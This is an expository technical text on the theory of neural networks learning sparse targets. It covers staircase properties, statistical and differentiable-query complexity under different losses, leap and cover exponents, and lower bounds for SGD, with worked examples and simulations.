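Here c is the contribution of the irrelevant directions to the neuron's input. The condition means that no force along S acts on a neuron with no weight along S, whatever its other weights are. In the example, S is the plane of y₂ and y₄. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, S is the plane of z₂ and z₃, and the calculation is nearly the same as for ±1 inputs.

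They proved that this property prevents learning in bounded time. Let h̄ be the average of h over z_S. For any fixed T, the test error up to time T is at least

E[(h − h̄)²] − C/√d,

where C depends on T but not on d. If h really depends on z_S, the bound is positive for large d, and order d samples are not enough. For √2y₁ + y₁y₃ + y₂y₄ it tends to E[(y₂y₄)²] = 1. This is the same floor that symmetry produces for ±1 inputs, but here the necessary condition already rules the target out and no separate exception is needed.

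The results for ±1 and Gaussian inputs do not always agree, because the square of a Gaussian input is not constant. One example is the target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂, for which, by symmetry, neurons respond only to z₁ + z₂ in both settings. With ±1 inputs, this does not in principle prevent the network from learning the target, since z₁z₂ = ½(z₁ + z₂)² − 1. With Gaussian inputs, z₁z₂ also depends on the difference z₁ − z₂, and the target has the reflective property with respect to that direction.

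The reflective property also depends on the activation. With σ(x) = x, σ′ is constant, and even the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has the property with respect to the plane of z₂ and z₃. This is the expected result, because a linear network can learn only linear functions. Chen and Ge showed that, for sufficiently expressive activations, the condition rules out essentially those targets that fail the merged-staircase property, suitably extended to Gaussian inputs, for at least one choice of perpendicular axes.

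Their sufficient condition follows a single neuron with output weight 1 and ignores the output of the network. Its weight vector ω in V starts at zero and obeys

dω/dt = E[h(z) σ′(ω·z) z].

The condition is that the Taylor expansion of ω(t) around t = 0, up to some finite order, does not stay within any smaller subspace of V. For a P-step staircase, the leading terms of the coordinates are proportional to t, t², t⁴ and so on, so an expansion to order 2^(P−1) is enough. This condition can be checked for an individual target, unlike the condition in the Boolean theorem, which covers almost all coefficients without identifying the exceptions.

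The training procedure again has two phases, but with an extra step. Functions of P inputs that each equal ±1 form a space of dimension 2^P, whereas polynomials in P Gaussian variables form an infinite-dimensional space. The second phase therefore uses the activation (1 + x)^n, where n is the degree of the target, so that the network can produce only polynomials of degree at most n.

Neurons from a single run of the first phase are not diverse enough for this. Suppose that P = 2 and that a neuron's weights are (a, a²), as they are to leading order, up to constants, for a two-step staircase. With n = 2, its output is

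(1 + az₁ + a²z₂)² = 1 + 2az₁ + 2a²z₂ + a²z₁² + 2a³z₁z₂ + a⁴z₂².

The coefficient of z₂ is twice that of z₁² in every neuron, and therefore in every combination of neurons, so the network could not produce z₂ without z₁². Chen and Ge solved this by running the first phase P times independently and averaging the weight vectors. With two runs, the weights are ½(a₁ + a₂) and ½(a₁² + a₂²). These no longer satisfy any fixed polynomial relation.

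With this procedure, the test error is at most C₁e^(−C₂t), where neither constant depends on d, and order d samples are enough. The theorem does not cover ordinary SGD, because it requires the averaging, a change of activation and knowledge of the target's degree. Chen and Ge conjectured that the averaging is unnecessary.

There is also a gap between their necessary and sufficient conditions. The necessary condition does not rule out a target if, for every S, some neuron with no weight along S would be pushed along S. The sufficient condition requires the particular path that starts at zero to leave every smaller subspace, and the path's Taylor expansion must already show this.

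## How many queries should a gradient method need?

The merged-staircase property describes two-layer networks trained with the squared loss on a number of samples proportional to d. To see what other models and losses could achieve, complexity theorists study an idealised learner that can obtain any gradient of any model, with a small error in each entry. In 2024, Joshi and colleagues worked out how many entries this learner needs to learn a sparse target under each loss.

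### Statistical queries

In the statistical query model, the learner never sees an individual sample. It chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, and asks for the average of φ over all possible samples. The answer can be any number v that satisfies

|v − E[φ(x, y)]| ≤ τ × √(E₀[φ(x, y)²]).

Here τ is the tolerance, and E₀ is the average when x and y are independent, so the square root measures the typical size of φ. The errors in the answers need not be random. A learner succeeds only if it always finds the support, whatever the support is and whichever answers within the tolerance it receives.

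Michael Kearns introduced the model in the 1990s and showed how to convert any algorithm that uses only such queries into one that tolerates randomly flipped labels. A learner with real data can answer a query by averaging φ over m samples, with an error of about 1/√m relative to the size of φ. Reaching tolerance τ therefore takes on the order of 1/τ² samples, which is about 100 for τ = 0.1 and 10,000 for τ = 0.01. Feldman (2016) calls this number the estimation complexity in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*.

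Answering q queries this way takes about q/τ² function evaluations, so q/τ² measures the total work. The number of samples can be much smaller, because one set of samples can serve many queries. For example, checking every triple of inputs for C = z₁z₂z₃ with d = 100 requires 161,700 averages, which can all be computed from the same samples.

### Gradients as queries

Take any model f(x; w) with parameters w, and a loss ℓ(f, y) whose derivative with respect to the prediction is ℓ′. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to one parameter w_i is

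E[ℓ′(f(x; w), y) × ∂f(x; w)/∂w_i].

This is the average of a function of x and y, so it is a statistical query, and a full gradient takes one query per parameter. For the two-layer network with d = N = 100, each gradient takes 10,100 queries.

Joshi and colleagues defined a differentiable learning query (DLQ) for the loss ℓ as a query of the form

φ(x, y) = ∂/∂ω ℓ(f(x, ω), y) at ω = 0,

where f is any differentiable model with a single parameter ω. The learner can choose a new model for every query. By the chain rule, φ(x, y) = ℓ′(u(x), y) g(x), where u is the model's prediction at ω = 0, g is its derivative there, and the learner can choose both freely. The three types of query differ in how they can use the label:

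| Query type | Functions the learner can average |
|---|---|
| statistical query (SQ) | any φ(x, y) |
| correlation statistical query (CSQ) | y g(x) for any g |
| DLQ for the loss ℓ | ℓ′(u(x), y) g(x) for any u and g |

For the squared loss, ℓ′(u, y) = −2(y − u), and the query becomes

−2y g(x) + 2u(x) g(x).

The second term does not contain the label. The learner knows how the inputs are distributed, so it can calculate that term's average without a query. The only new information is E[y g(x)], the correlation of the label with a function of the input. Gradients of the squared loss are therefore no more informative than CSQs. The same is true of the cross-entropy loss for labels 0 and 1, whose derivative is the predicted probability minus y.

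The absolute loss |u − y| has the derivative sign(u − y), so its gradients depend on whether the label y is above or below the prediction u. The learner can move this threshold by changing u.

### Detectable sets

A query can reveal several relevant inputs at once even if it reveals none of them individually. For inputs of ±1, a set U of relevant inputs is detectable if

E[T(y) × ∏_{i∈U} z_i] ≠ 0

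for some function T that the query type allows. CSQs allow only T(y) = y. DLQs allow T(y) = ℓ′(u, y) for any constant u, and SQs allow every T for which T(y) has a finite mean square. For other input distributions, the definition replaces each z_i with any function of z_i that averages to zero.

Applying T to the labels replaces the target h(z) with T(h(z)). With T(y) = y, the detectable sets are those whose monomials have nonzero Fourier coefficients in h. Other choices of T can introduce monomials that h lacks.

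The target B = z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₂z₃z₄ shows how much this can change. Its label depends only on how many of the four relevant inputs equal −1, so we can sort the 16 possible inputs into five groups. The last three columns add up each product over all the cases in a group:

| Inputs equal to −1 | Cases | y | y z₁ | sign(y) z₁ | y³ z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 64 |
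| 1 | 4 | −2 | −4 | −2 | −16 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | −16 |
| 4 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 1 | 64 |
| Total | 16 | | 0 | −2 | 96 |

In the second row, for example, z₁ is +1 in three cases and −1 in one, which adds up to 2, and multiplying by y = −2 gives −4. Dividing the totals by 16 gives

E[y z₁] = 0, E[sign(y) z₁] = −⅛ and E[y³ z₁] = 6.

The first average is zero because the two extreme groups cancel the two groups with labels of ±2. Taking the sign of the labels gives the extreme groups less weight and cubing the labels gives them more, so in both cases the average is no longer zero. The absolute loss therefore detects each relevant input of B separately, and it moves all four relevant weights away from zero at the start of training. A loss whose derivative contains y³, such as (y − u)² + (y − u)⁴, also detects each relevant input separately.

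A different threshold, 3, works for both B and the staircase A = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄. In both targets, the label equals 4 only when all four relevant inputs are +1. If the model predicts 3 for every input, the gradient of the absolute loss thresholds the label at 3, and E[sign(y − 3) z_i] = 2/16 = ⅛ for each relevant input.

### The leap and the cover exponent

An adaptive learner chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, so it can build up the support gradually. It goes through detectable sets in some order until together they contain the whole support. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any one set adds, minimized over all choices of sets and orders. For the squared loss, a leap of 1 is the merged-staircase property.

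A learner that has to fix all its queries in advance cannot build on earlier discoveries. For each relevant input, it has to find an entire detectable set containing that input at once. Each relevant input has a smallest such set, and the cover exponent is the size of the largest of these smallest sets. This exponent is never smaller than the leap.

| Target | CSQ leap | CSQ cover | SQ leap | SQ cover |
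|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B = z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C = z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For A, correlations reveal z₁ first, and each later monomial adds one input. But a learner with fixed queries has to find all four inputs together, because z₄ occurs only in the last monomial. For B, whichever monomial the learner starts with adds three inputs. In the last target, z₃ and z₄ affect the label only through their product, so flipping both leaves the label unchanged, and no function of the label can reveal one without the other.

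The cover exponent measures how hard it is to find the support, which can be much easier than fitting the target with features fixed in advance. For example, the target z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has CSQ cover exponent 1 because each relevant input appears alone in a degree-1 term, but a linear method needs on the order of d⁴ samples to fit the last term.

Both exponents are infinite if some relevant input belongs to no detectable set. Suppose the label is z₁ plus Gaussian noise whose variance is 1 when z₂ = 1 and 4 when z₂ = −1. The average label for given inputs is z₁, so correlation queries cannot detect z₂, however precise the answers. An SQ learner can detect z₂ using y², since E[y² z₂] = ½ × 2 − ½ × 5 = −1.5. Minimising the squared loss does not require z₂, because the best prediction is z₁. In a similar example, Joshi and colleagues observe that the inputs a loss can detect are enough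 to minimise that loss, even if they do not determine the full distribution of the labels.

### How the exponents determine the number of queries

The main theorem of the 2024 paper applies to SQs, CSQs and the DLQs of any loss. Let k be the leap for the chosen query type. For some constants c and C that do not depend on d:

- An adaptive learner can find the support with Cd^k queries and a constant tolerance.
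- No adaptive learner can find it if q/τ² ≤ cd^k, provided that a condition on the labels holds.

Both statements hold for queries fixed in advance when k is the cover exponent. The lower bounds apply even if the learner knows the function h and only has to find which inputs are relevant. Under mild conditions, a learner that doesn't know h can match the upper bounds by trying random combinations of test functions.

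For A with d = 100, the upper bound comes from a learner that first queries E[y x_i] for all 100 inputs. The answer is 1 for z₁ and 0 for the rest, apart from the allowed errors. The learner then queries E[y z₁ x_i] for the other 99 inputs, which identifies z₂, and continues in the same way with z₁z₂ and z₁z₂z₃. This takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 queries. If it had to fix its queries in advance and could use only correlations, it would query all 3,921,225 sets of four inputs.

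For B, a learner using correlations has to search through 161,700 sets of three inputs, whether or not it can adapt its queries. With the absolute loss, it needs only the 100 averages E[sign(y − 3) x_i], which are ⅛ for the relevant inputs and 0 for the others. The tolerance has to be finer, about 1/16 instead of ¼, but q/τ² still falls from 2.6 million to about 26,000.

A learner can also ask fewer queries at a finer tolerance. To find z₁ in A, it can number the inputs in binary, which takes seven digits for d = 100. For each digit, it asks for the average of

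(1/√d) × Σ y x_i,

where the sum runs over the inputs that have a 1 in that position. The average is 1/10 if z₁ is one of them and 0 otherwise, so seven answers spell out the number of z₁. The errors must now stay below 1/20, and q/τ² rises from 1,600 for 100 separate queries to about 5,600. In general, about log d queries can be enough, at the cost of an extra factor of log d in q/τ².

### Why fewer queries are not enough

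The lower bound for C has a short proof. Consider a query y g(x), where g has mean square 1. The true answer is g's Fourier coefficient on the product of the three relevant inputs. The squares of g's coefficients add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² products have a coefficient larger than τ in absolute value. For every other triple, an answer of 0 is within the tolerance.

If all the answers are 0, each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² triples. With d = 100 and τ = 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 of the 161,700 candidates, so the learner needs at least 1,617 queries. This bound holds for any g, including the gradients of a very large network.

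The general proof assumes the learner already knows which inputs it could reach with leaps smaller than k. It then compares the true distribution with one in which the label depends only on those inputs. A query can distinguish the two only through a detectable set that contains at least k of the remaining inputs. If the support is random, the chance that k relevant inputs occupy k given positions is of order d^(−k). Joshi and colleagues used this to show that the squared difference between the query's means under the two distributions, averaged over supports, is at most of order d^(−k) × E₀[φ²]. If q/τ² is well below d^k, the answers from the simpler distribution are within the tolerance for many supports at once, so the learner cannot tell these supports apart.

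For fixed queries, the comparison distribution removes the label's dependence on only one input, the one whose smallest detectable set is largest. The learner chooses these queries before it knows where the other relevant inputs are, so it cannot use those inputs to design the queries. The probability of a match therefore depends on the size of the whole detectable set, which gives the cover exponent.

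The lower bound requires that the labels not reveal the relevant inputs too exactly. Specifically, when any subset of the relevant inputs is replaced with fresh draws independent of the label, the density of the original distribution relative to the altered one must have a finite mean square. Inputs with finitely many possible values always satisfy this condition, so the theorem covers ±1 inputs even when the labels have no noise.

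It can fail when noiseless labels depend on continuous inputs. Suppose the label equals one of 100 Gaussian inputs. Two different inputs are never exactly equal, so the learner can query how often the label equals any input in a given group, and the answer is always 1 or 0. Seven such queries give the binary digits of the relevant input's index. With d inputs, the number of queries grows like log d instead of d. A small amount of noise in the label makes these exact comparisons useless. For CSQs, and for DLQs with piecewise smooth losses such as the absolute loss, the lower bound holds without the condition.

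*Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) applies this framework's definition of restricted queries to targets that depend on a single direction in input space. In *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) asked how wide a network must be for its own gradients to supply enough queries. They studied products of k inputs, with a learner whose first layer cannot change while every gradient entry reads as zero. Up to logarithmic factors, the support becomes detectable once the network has about d^(k−1)τ² sufficiently different neurons. Each neuron has d first-layer weights, so this amounts to about d^kτ² queries, which agrees with the 2024 theorem.

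For k = 3, that means on the order of d² neurons at a constant tolerance, or a constant number of neurons at a tolerance of about 1/d. With suitably chosen weights, the initial gradients then identify the support. Singh and colleagues proved this for a specially designed update rule, so a standard network trained by SGD may need more.

### Which losses are as powerful as SQ?

The choice of loss cannot reduce the leap if the labels take only two values. With labels of ±1, any query splits into

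φ(x, y) = ½[φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1)] + ½y[φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)].

The first part does not contain the label and the second is a correlation with it, so SQs and CSQs detect the same sets. *Non-Evolvability of Monotone DNF under the Uniform Distribution* (2026) uses the same identity to extend a lower bound from CSQs to all SQs, for formulas that are ORs of ANDs of inputs. For C, the identity means that no loss can bring the leap below 3.

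With more than two label values, the gap can be as large as the number of relevant inputs. If the label is the product of P Gaussian inputs, the CSQ leap is P but the SQ leap is 1, because when the label is large in absolute value, each relevant input is more likely to be large in absolute value too.

Joshi and colleagues showed that, for any target, the absolute loss and the hinge loss, max(1 − uy, 0), detect every set that SQs can detect, though the hinge loss requires labels with a finite mean square. The exponential loss, e^(−uy), does too if the labels are bounded. The absolute loss works because sums of the step functions sign(u − y) with different thresholds u can approximate any function T(y). If the product of a given monomial with each step function averaged to zero, its product with T would too. So whenever some T detects a set, some step function does too.

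Other losses lie strictly between CSQ and SQ. Take six relevant inputs and the label

y = z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅ + z₆).

Every monomial of y contains five inputs, so the CSQ leap is 5. The derivative of the loss ½(y − u)² + ¼(y − u)⁴ also contains y² and y³. The square y² = 6 + 2(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + …) contains every pair of inputs, while y³ has only monomials of three or five inputs, so the leap for this loss is 2. An SQ learner can also use y⁵, which contains each input as a monomial on its own, so its leap is 1.

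A loss can also be worse than the squared loss. For y = z₁ + z₂, the squared loss has leap 1 (the CSQ leap), but the artificial loss (u − y²)² has leap 2 because it depends on the label only through y² = 2 + 2z₁z₂.

### What query bounds do not rule out

SGD can do worse than query bounds suggest, because the idealised learner can switch to a new model for every query, whereas SGD can only compute gradients at the weights that training has reached. SGD can also do better, because the lower bounds allow worst-case errors, whereas the errors in a real gradient come from random sampling, and a learner may be able to exploit their structure. SGD can also reuse samples, which lets it use more than correlations even with the squared loss.

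The classic example is a product of inputs with noiseless labels. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, each sample becomes a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination learns the product quickly. If the product can contain any number of inputs, no SQ learner can find it with a number of queries polynomial in d. In 2016, Feldman described linear equations over finite fields as the only known problem with such a large gap between SQ learners and all efficient algorithms. But Gaussian elimination is fragile here, because a few wrong labels are enough to make the equations inconsistent.

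SGD can carry out an algorithm like Gaussian elimination on a network designed for it. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath et al., 2021) shows that whether SGD can do this depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ to which each gradient entry is rounded. If ρ < 1/(8b), for any algorithm that learns from samples, there is a network on which SGD does almost as well. The network has polynomial size if the algorithm runs in polynomial time. For batches of 150, eleven bits of precision are enough.

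The average of b zeros and ones is a multiple of 1/b, so with fine enough precision the learner can recover exactly how many samples in a batch have a given property. Using fresh batches, it adds conditions on one input after another until exactly one sample in a batch meets them all, and then reads off the rest of that sample. The network's weights store the collected samples, and its layers are a circuit that runs the algorithm on them.

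If gradients are coarse enough that bρ² exceeds a constant times log(Tp), SGD can do no more than an SQ learner on any network. Here b is the batch size, ρ is the gradient precision, T is the number of steps and p is the number of parameters. Conversely, for every SQ algorithm there is a network on which SGD matches it, whatever the batch size. Joshi and colleagues point out that little can be inferred about standard networks from ones built for emulation. They expect their own bounds to describe one-pass SGD on ordinary models in many cases.

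Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the formal link between statistical query (SQ) bounds and SGD tenuous, and list problems such as tensor PCA where the bounds are too pessimistic. They prove lower bounds directly for standard SGD, with one sample per step and no added noise. As long as the expected gradients are weak, the first-layer weights behave much like a random walk and hardly align with the relevant directions. These results confirm, for a broad class of networks, sample requirements that earlier work had established only for SQ algorithms or modified forms of SGD.

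Computational hardness results apply to every algorithm, but so far they concern harder versions of the problem. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) derives such a result from a standard assumption in lattice-based cryptography, that distinguishing noisy linear equations modulo q from random numbers takes time exponential in the number of unknowns. If this is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all sparse targets whose number of relevant inputs P grows faster than log log d × log log log d.

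The proof turns decryption into a sparse target by expanding each encrypted message into large tables, arranged so that the secret key determines which few entries decryption has to read. An efficient learner for sparse targets could then predict the encrypted bits and break the assumption. For P up to order log d, and under a mild condition on how P grows, the proof also rules out running times of d raised to a power much smaller than P/(log P × log log d). Trying every support takes time d^(O(P)), so little room for improvement remains.

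This does not settle the case of fixed P and uniform ±1 inputs. Vardi's theorem applies to learners that must work for every input distribution, and the paper lists uniform inputs as an open question. With P fixed, trying every possible support takes time polynomial in d, so the question is how small the exponent of d can be.

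## Do the training dynamics agree with the query predictions?

Unlike the idealised query learner, SGD has to work with the gradients of a single network. In 2024, Joshi and colleagues checked whether the leap still predicts what a two-layer network learns from ±1 inputs. With a number of samples proportional to d, the network finds all the relevant inputs if the leap for its loss is 1 and misses some if the leap is larger, as the theory predicts. Theory and training agree less closely on the resources training needs, and the proof that the test error becomes small requires a modified form of training.

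### Which inputs the network finds

The theorem concerns the dimension-free dynamics for a loss ℓ, which start with all weights on the relevant inputs at zero.

- If the leap for ℓ is greater than 1, there are at least two relevant inputs on which the network's output never depends, however long training lasts.
- If the leap is 1 and ℓ is analytic in the prediction (equal to its Taylor series around every point), then for almost every initial value of the output offset, the output at some time depends on all P relevant inputs.

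The "at least two" claim requires every relevant input to belong to some detectable set. If an input belongs to none, the leap is infinite, and that input can be the only one missing.

To see why a larger leap leaves inputs out, build up the support from detectable sets that each add at most one new input, until no more can be added. Let Ω be the relevant inputs that remain, and suppose their weights are all zero. The weight on an input z_i in Ω moves with velocity

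du_i/dt = −a E[ℓ′(f(z), y) σ′(u·z + sG) z_i].

Now hold the inputs outside Ω and the Gaussian variable G fixed. The prediction is then a fixed number c, σ′ is fixed too, and only the average of ℓ′(c, y) z_i over the remaining randomness matters. That average is a weighted sum of the terms

E[ℓ′(c, y) z_i × (a product of inputs outside Ω)],

with one term for each possible product. If any of these were nonzero, z_i and the inputs in the product would form a detectable set with only one new input, so z_i would not be in Ω. The velocity is therefore zero. Grönwall's inequality then shows that the weights stay at zero, just as in the proof for the squared loss.

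The prediction c can differ between combinations of inputs, so the argument holds only if all of these averages are zero at every possible c. This is why the definition of a detectable set for a loss allows ℓ′(u, y) with any constant u.

### How a leap of 1 starts the training

At the start, the network predicts the same number c̄ for every input. Its first-layer weights therefore begin to move as they would under the squared loss with a different target,

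h̃(z) = −E[ℓ′(c̄, y) | z].

For the target B = z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₂z₃z₄, the absolute loss and c̄ = 0, this h̃ is sign(B), whose Fourier coefficient on each single input is −⅛. In general, the weights initially grow according to the Fourier coefficients of h̃. If h̃ has the merged-staircase property, all relevant weights move away from zero unless cancellations occur between symmetric inputs.

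A leap of 1 guarantees that each set the network needs is detectable at some constant prediction, but different sets might require different predictions. If the loss is analytic, the coefficient of h̃ on a given monomial is an analytic function of c̄, so it is zero either everywhere or only at isolated points. There are finitely many monomials, so almost every c̄ gives a nonzero coefficient on all the detectable ones.

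The absolute loss has a kink, so it is not analytic, and for some targets no single constant prediction c̄ works. Suppose the label is 10 + z₂ when z₁ = 1 and −10 + z₃ when z₁ = −1. The gradient depends only on whether the label is above or below the prediction, so a constant prediction between 9 and 11 gives a signal about z₂ but not z₃, and one between −11 and −9 gives a signal about z₃ but not z₂. Predictions between −9 and 9 give a signal only about z₁. A query learner can try two thresholds. A network that starts at 0 first has to learn z₁ and move its predictions for the two cases towards 10 and −10. It could then learn z₂ and z₃, but the theorem does not cover this second stage.

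Joshi and colleagues write out the proof only for leaps above 1. The mechanism for a leap of 1 comes from their analysis of a second theorem, about training one layer at a time.

### From finding the inputs to fitting the target

A network can learn to depend on every relevant input without reaching a small test error. The symmetric target z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ has leap 1 under the squared loss, and the network comes to depend on all four inputs, but its error never falls below 1. This is still a success under the query theory, which only requires identifying the support.

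In 2024, Joshi and colleagues wrote that it is challenging to prove directly that the dimension-free dynamics reach a near-minimal error. They instead trained the first layer and then the output weights, adapting a schedule that Abbe and colleagues had used for the squared loss. If the leap is 1, this procedure brings the excess test error below any fixed ε with probability at least 9/10, using order d samples and a constant number of neurons. The excess test error is the expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any function of the inputs could achieve.

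The theorem has several special conditions:

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| ℓ is analytic | almost every initial offset gives a signal about all detectable sets |
| ℓ is convex | training the output weights reaches the lowest possible error |
| ℓ′ grows at most linearly and ℓ″ is bounded | SGD stays close to its large-d limit |
| the activation is (1 + x)^L with L ≥ 2^(8P) | the neurons become diverse enough to fit any function of the relevant inputs |
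| each input has its own random step-size factor between ½ and 3/2 | symmetric inputs no longer move together |

In the second phase, the network's output is linear in the weights being trained, so a convex loss is also convex in those weights. After k steps of size η, the error exceeds that of any chosen comparison network by at most D²/(2ηk), where D is the distance between the comparison network's output weights and the starting ones. Halving this bound takes twice as many steps, whereas the bound for the squared loss shrinks exponentially. The comparison network need not be a minimiser, which matters for the logistic loss because, on perfectly predictable labels, it keeps falling as the output grows and never reaches a minimum.

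The step-size factors handle the exceptional targets that the 2022 theorem excludes. Let κ_i be the factor for input i. In z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄, the early growth of the four relevant weights is proportional to κ₁, κ₂, κ₁κ₃ and κ₂κ₄. With random factors, these four values almost surely differ. This theorem holds for every target of leap 1 and almost all step sizes, while the 2022 theorem holds for almost all coefficients. Every one of the d inputs gets a random factor, so the procedure can be run without knowing the support. According to Joshi and colleagues, equal step sizes would also work if one excluded the exceptional targets or studied the dynamics for order log d steps.

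The theorem shows that the choice of loss matters for B. The loss (u − y) arcsinh(u − y) is convex and analytic, satisfies the bounds on its derivatives, and detects every set that statistical queries can. Order d samples are therefore enough to learn B with this loss, while under the squared loss the dimension-free dynamics never leave their starting point.

In their 2024 conference slides, Joshi and colleagues summarise the result by saying that online SGD strongly learns every target of leap 1 from order d samples. For ordinary training of both layers, they proved only the weaker claim that the output comes to depend on every relevant input.

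### A simulation with three losses

The simulation uses ordinary online SGD with one sample per step and no weight penalty. The target has the four monomials of B, with coefficients that Joshi and colleagues drew uniformly from [−2, 2]. They trained the network ten times for each of d = 100, 300 and 500, with a step size proportional to 1/d, and plotted the mean squared test error against the rescaled time t. If training time is proportional to d, the curve stays in the same place on this axis as d increases.

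| Loss | Leap | Dimension-free dynamics | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u − y)² | 3 | stay at the start | leaves its plateau after a number of steps that grows faster than d |
| \|u − y\| | 1 | learn the target in bounded time | learns it in order d steps |
| (u − y)² + \|u − y\|³ | 1 | learn the target in bounded time | learns it in order d steps |

With random coefficients, B's labels still contain information about single inputs. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the coefficients of the three monomials that include z₁, the cube of the label contains the term 6c₁c₂c₃z₁, because every other input appears twice in the product of those monomials and cancels. Unequal coefficients also remove the symmetry between B's four inputs.

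The third loss shows that adding one term to the squared loss is enough. For B itself and an initial output of zero, the third loss's gradient has an average correlation of 3 with each relevant input, all from the cubic term, compared with −⅛ for the absolute loss.

A control experiment with the target z₁z₂z₃ shows that these two losses do not speed up training on every target. Its labels are ±1, so its leap is 3 for all three losses, and SGD needed order d² steps with each.

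Between d = 100 and d = 500, a linear training time grows 5-fold and a quadratic one 25-fold, so three values of d are enough to tell these apart, but not to rule out an extra factor of log d, which would grow by only 35%. The absolute loss violates the assumptions of both theorems, and so does the third loss, whose second derivative is unbounded and has a kink at u = y. The simulation is therefore better read as evidence that the leap is a good predictor beyond the proved cases than as a check of the theorems.

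### Why SGD needs more samples than the query count suggests

For a leap of 1, the idealised learner needs order d queries at a constant tolerance. Online SGD with one sample per step takes order d steps, and each step updates d first-layer weights per neuron, so with a constant number of neurons it uses order d² operations. Layer-wise training computes a constant number of gradients, which have order d entries in total, matching the order of the learner's query count. But it averages each entry over order d samples, so it also uses order d² operations.

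The queries themselves do not need so much data. For the target z₁ with d = 10,000, the average of y x_i can be estimated for every input from the same samples. The true average is 1 for the relevant input and 0 for the rest. About 120 samples are enough to keep all 9,999 irrelevant estimates below ½ with 99% probability, so the search takes about 1.2 million multiplications, compared with on the order of 100 million for a d² method.

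A neuron trained on the same 120 samples cannot use them effectively. Suppose its weights start at zero and each sample adds y x to them, ignoring the step size. The weight on z₁ is then 120. The other weights are sums of 120 random signs, typically about 11 in size, with the largest around 45. The weight on z₁ is clearly the largest, but the neuron's output depends on the weighted sum of all the inputs. On a new sample, z₁ contributes ±120, while the 9,999 irrelevant inputs together contribute noise of about 1,100. After n samples the signal is n and the noise is about √(nd), so the signal dominates only once n is well above d.

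Joshi and colleagues trace this inefficiency to the rotational symmetry of the network. If we rotate all the inputs and initial weight vectors together, every product w·x stays the same and each update rotates too. Gaussian initial weights have the same distribution after a rotation, so the network learns a target that depends on a few coordinates no faster than the same function of a few rotated directions. Order log d samples can identify one of d coordinates, but finding a direction takes order d samples because it could point anywhere in d-dimensional space. For products of inputs, Joshi and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Margalit Glasgow for this lower bound, and they infer that a rotationally symmetric method has a running time of at least order d².

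Barzilai and Shamir have since proved a bound of this kind without using queries. For Gaussian inputs, standard SGD on a two-layer network needs order d samples even if the label correlates directly with a single direction. Their theorem uses the correlation loss −y f(x), whose gradient is scaled by the label instead of the remaining error.

A training method can need fewer samples if it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Joshi and colleagues suggest a sparse initialization and an ℓ1 penalty, which they say can reduce the number of samples to order log d. An ℓ1 penalty shrinks every nonzero weight by the same amount. In the example above, subtracting 60 from the size of each weight leaves 60 on z₁ and zero on every irrelevant input. The usual squared penalty would instead shrink all weights by the same proportion, which leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged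 and preserves the rotational symmetry.

Barzilai and Shamir cite a 2020 theorem by Amid and Warmuth that supports this idea for the target z₁. With the squared loss, SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network identifies the relevant input after order log d steps. Linear scaling is therefore a property of networks with rotationally symmetric initial weights, and other networks can learn some of the same targets from far fewer than order d samples.

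### Worst-case errors and sampling noise

Query bounds assume worst-case errors instead of sampling noise, and Barzilai and Shamir used the same simple target to show how much this can matter. In their version of the query model, each answer is a whole vector, such as the gradient for one neuron, and the error can be any vector of length up to τ. They proved that a learner may need at least ½τ²d queries to identify the relevant input.

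For the query y x/√d, again with d = 10,000, the true average is a vector with one nonzero entry of 0.01. An adversary can hide this entry with an error of length 0.01. With 120 real samples the error is much longer, about 0.09, but it is spread over all 10,000 entries. Each is off by only about 0.0009, so the nonzero entry is easy to see. Converting the query bound into a number of samples would give a power of d, although order log d samples are enough.

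The bounds of Joshi and colleagues avoid this mistake because their tolerance applies to each gradient entry separately. But their lower bounds still assume worst-case errors, so they do not by themselves prove that SGD fails.

Barzilai and Shamir showed that real sampling noise does not help SGD learn some hard targets, such as sin(v·x) with Gaussian inputs and an unknown vector v of length √d. Earlier proofs that gradient methods fail on such targets assumed adversarial errors. Barzilai and Shamir proved the failure for standard SGD with the correlation loss on two-layer networks of polynomial width. For e^(d^(1/3)) steps, the loss stays exponentially close to its initial value, relative to the size of the neurons' outputs. This holds even if the network's activation is a sine, so that a single neuron could represent the target.

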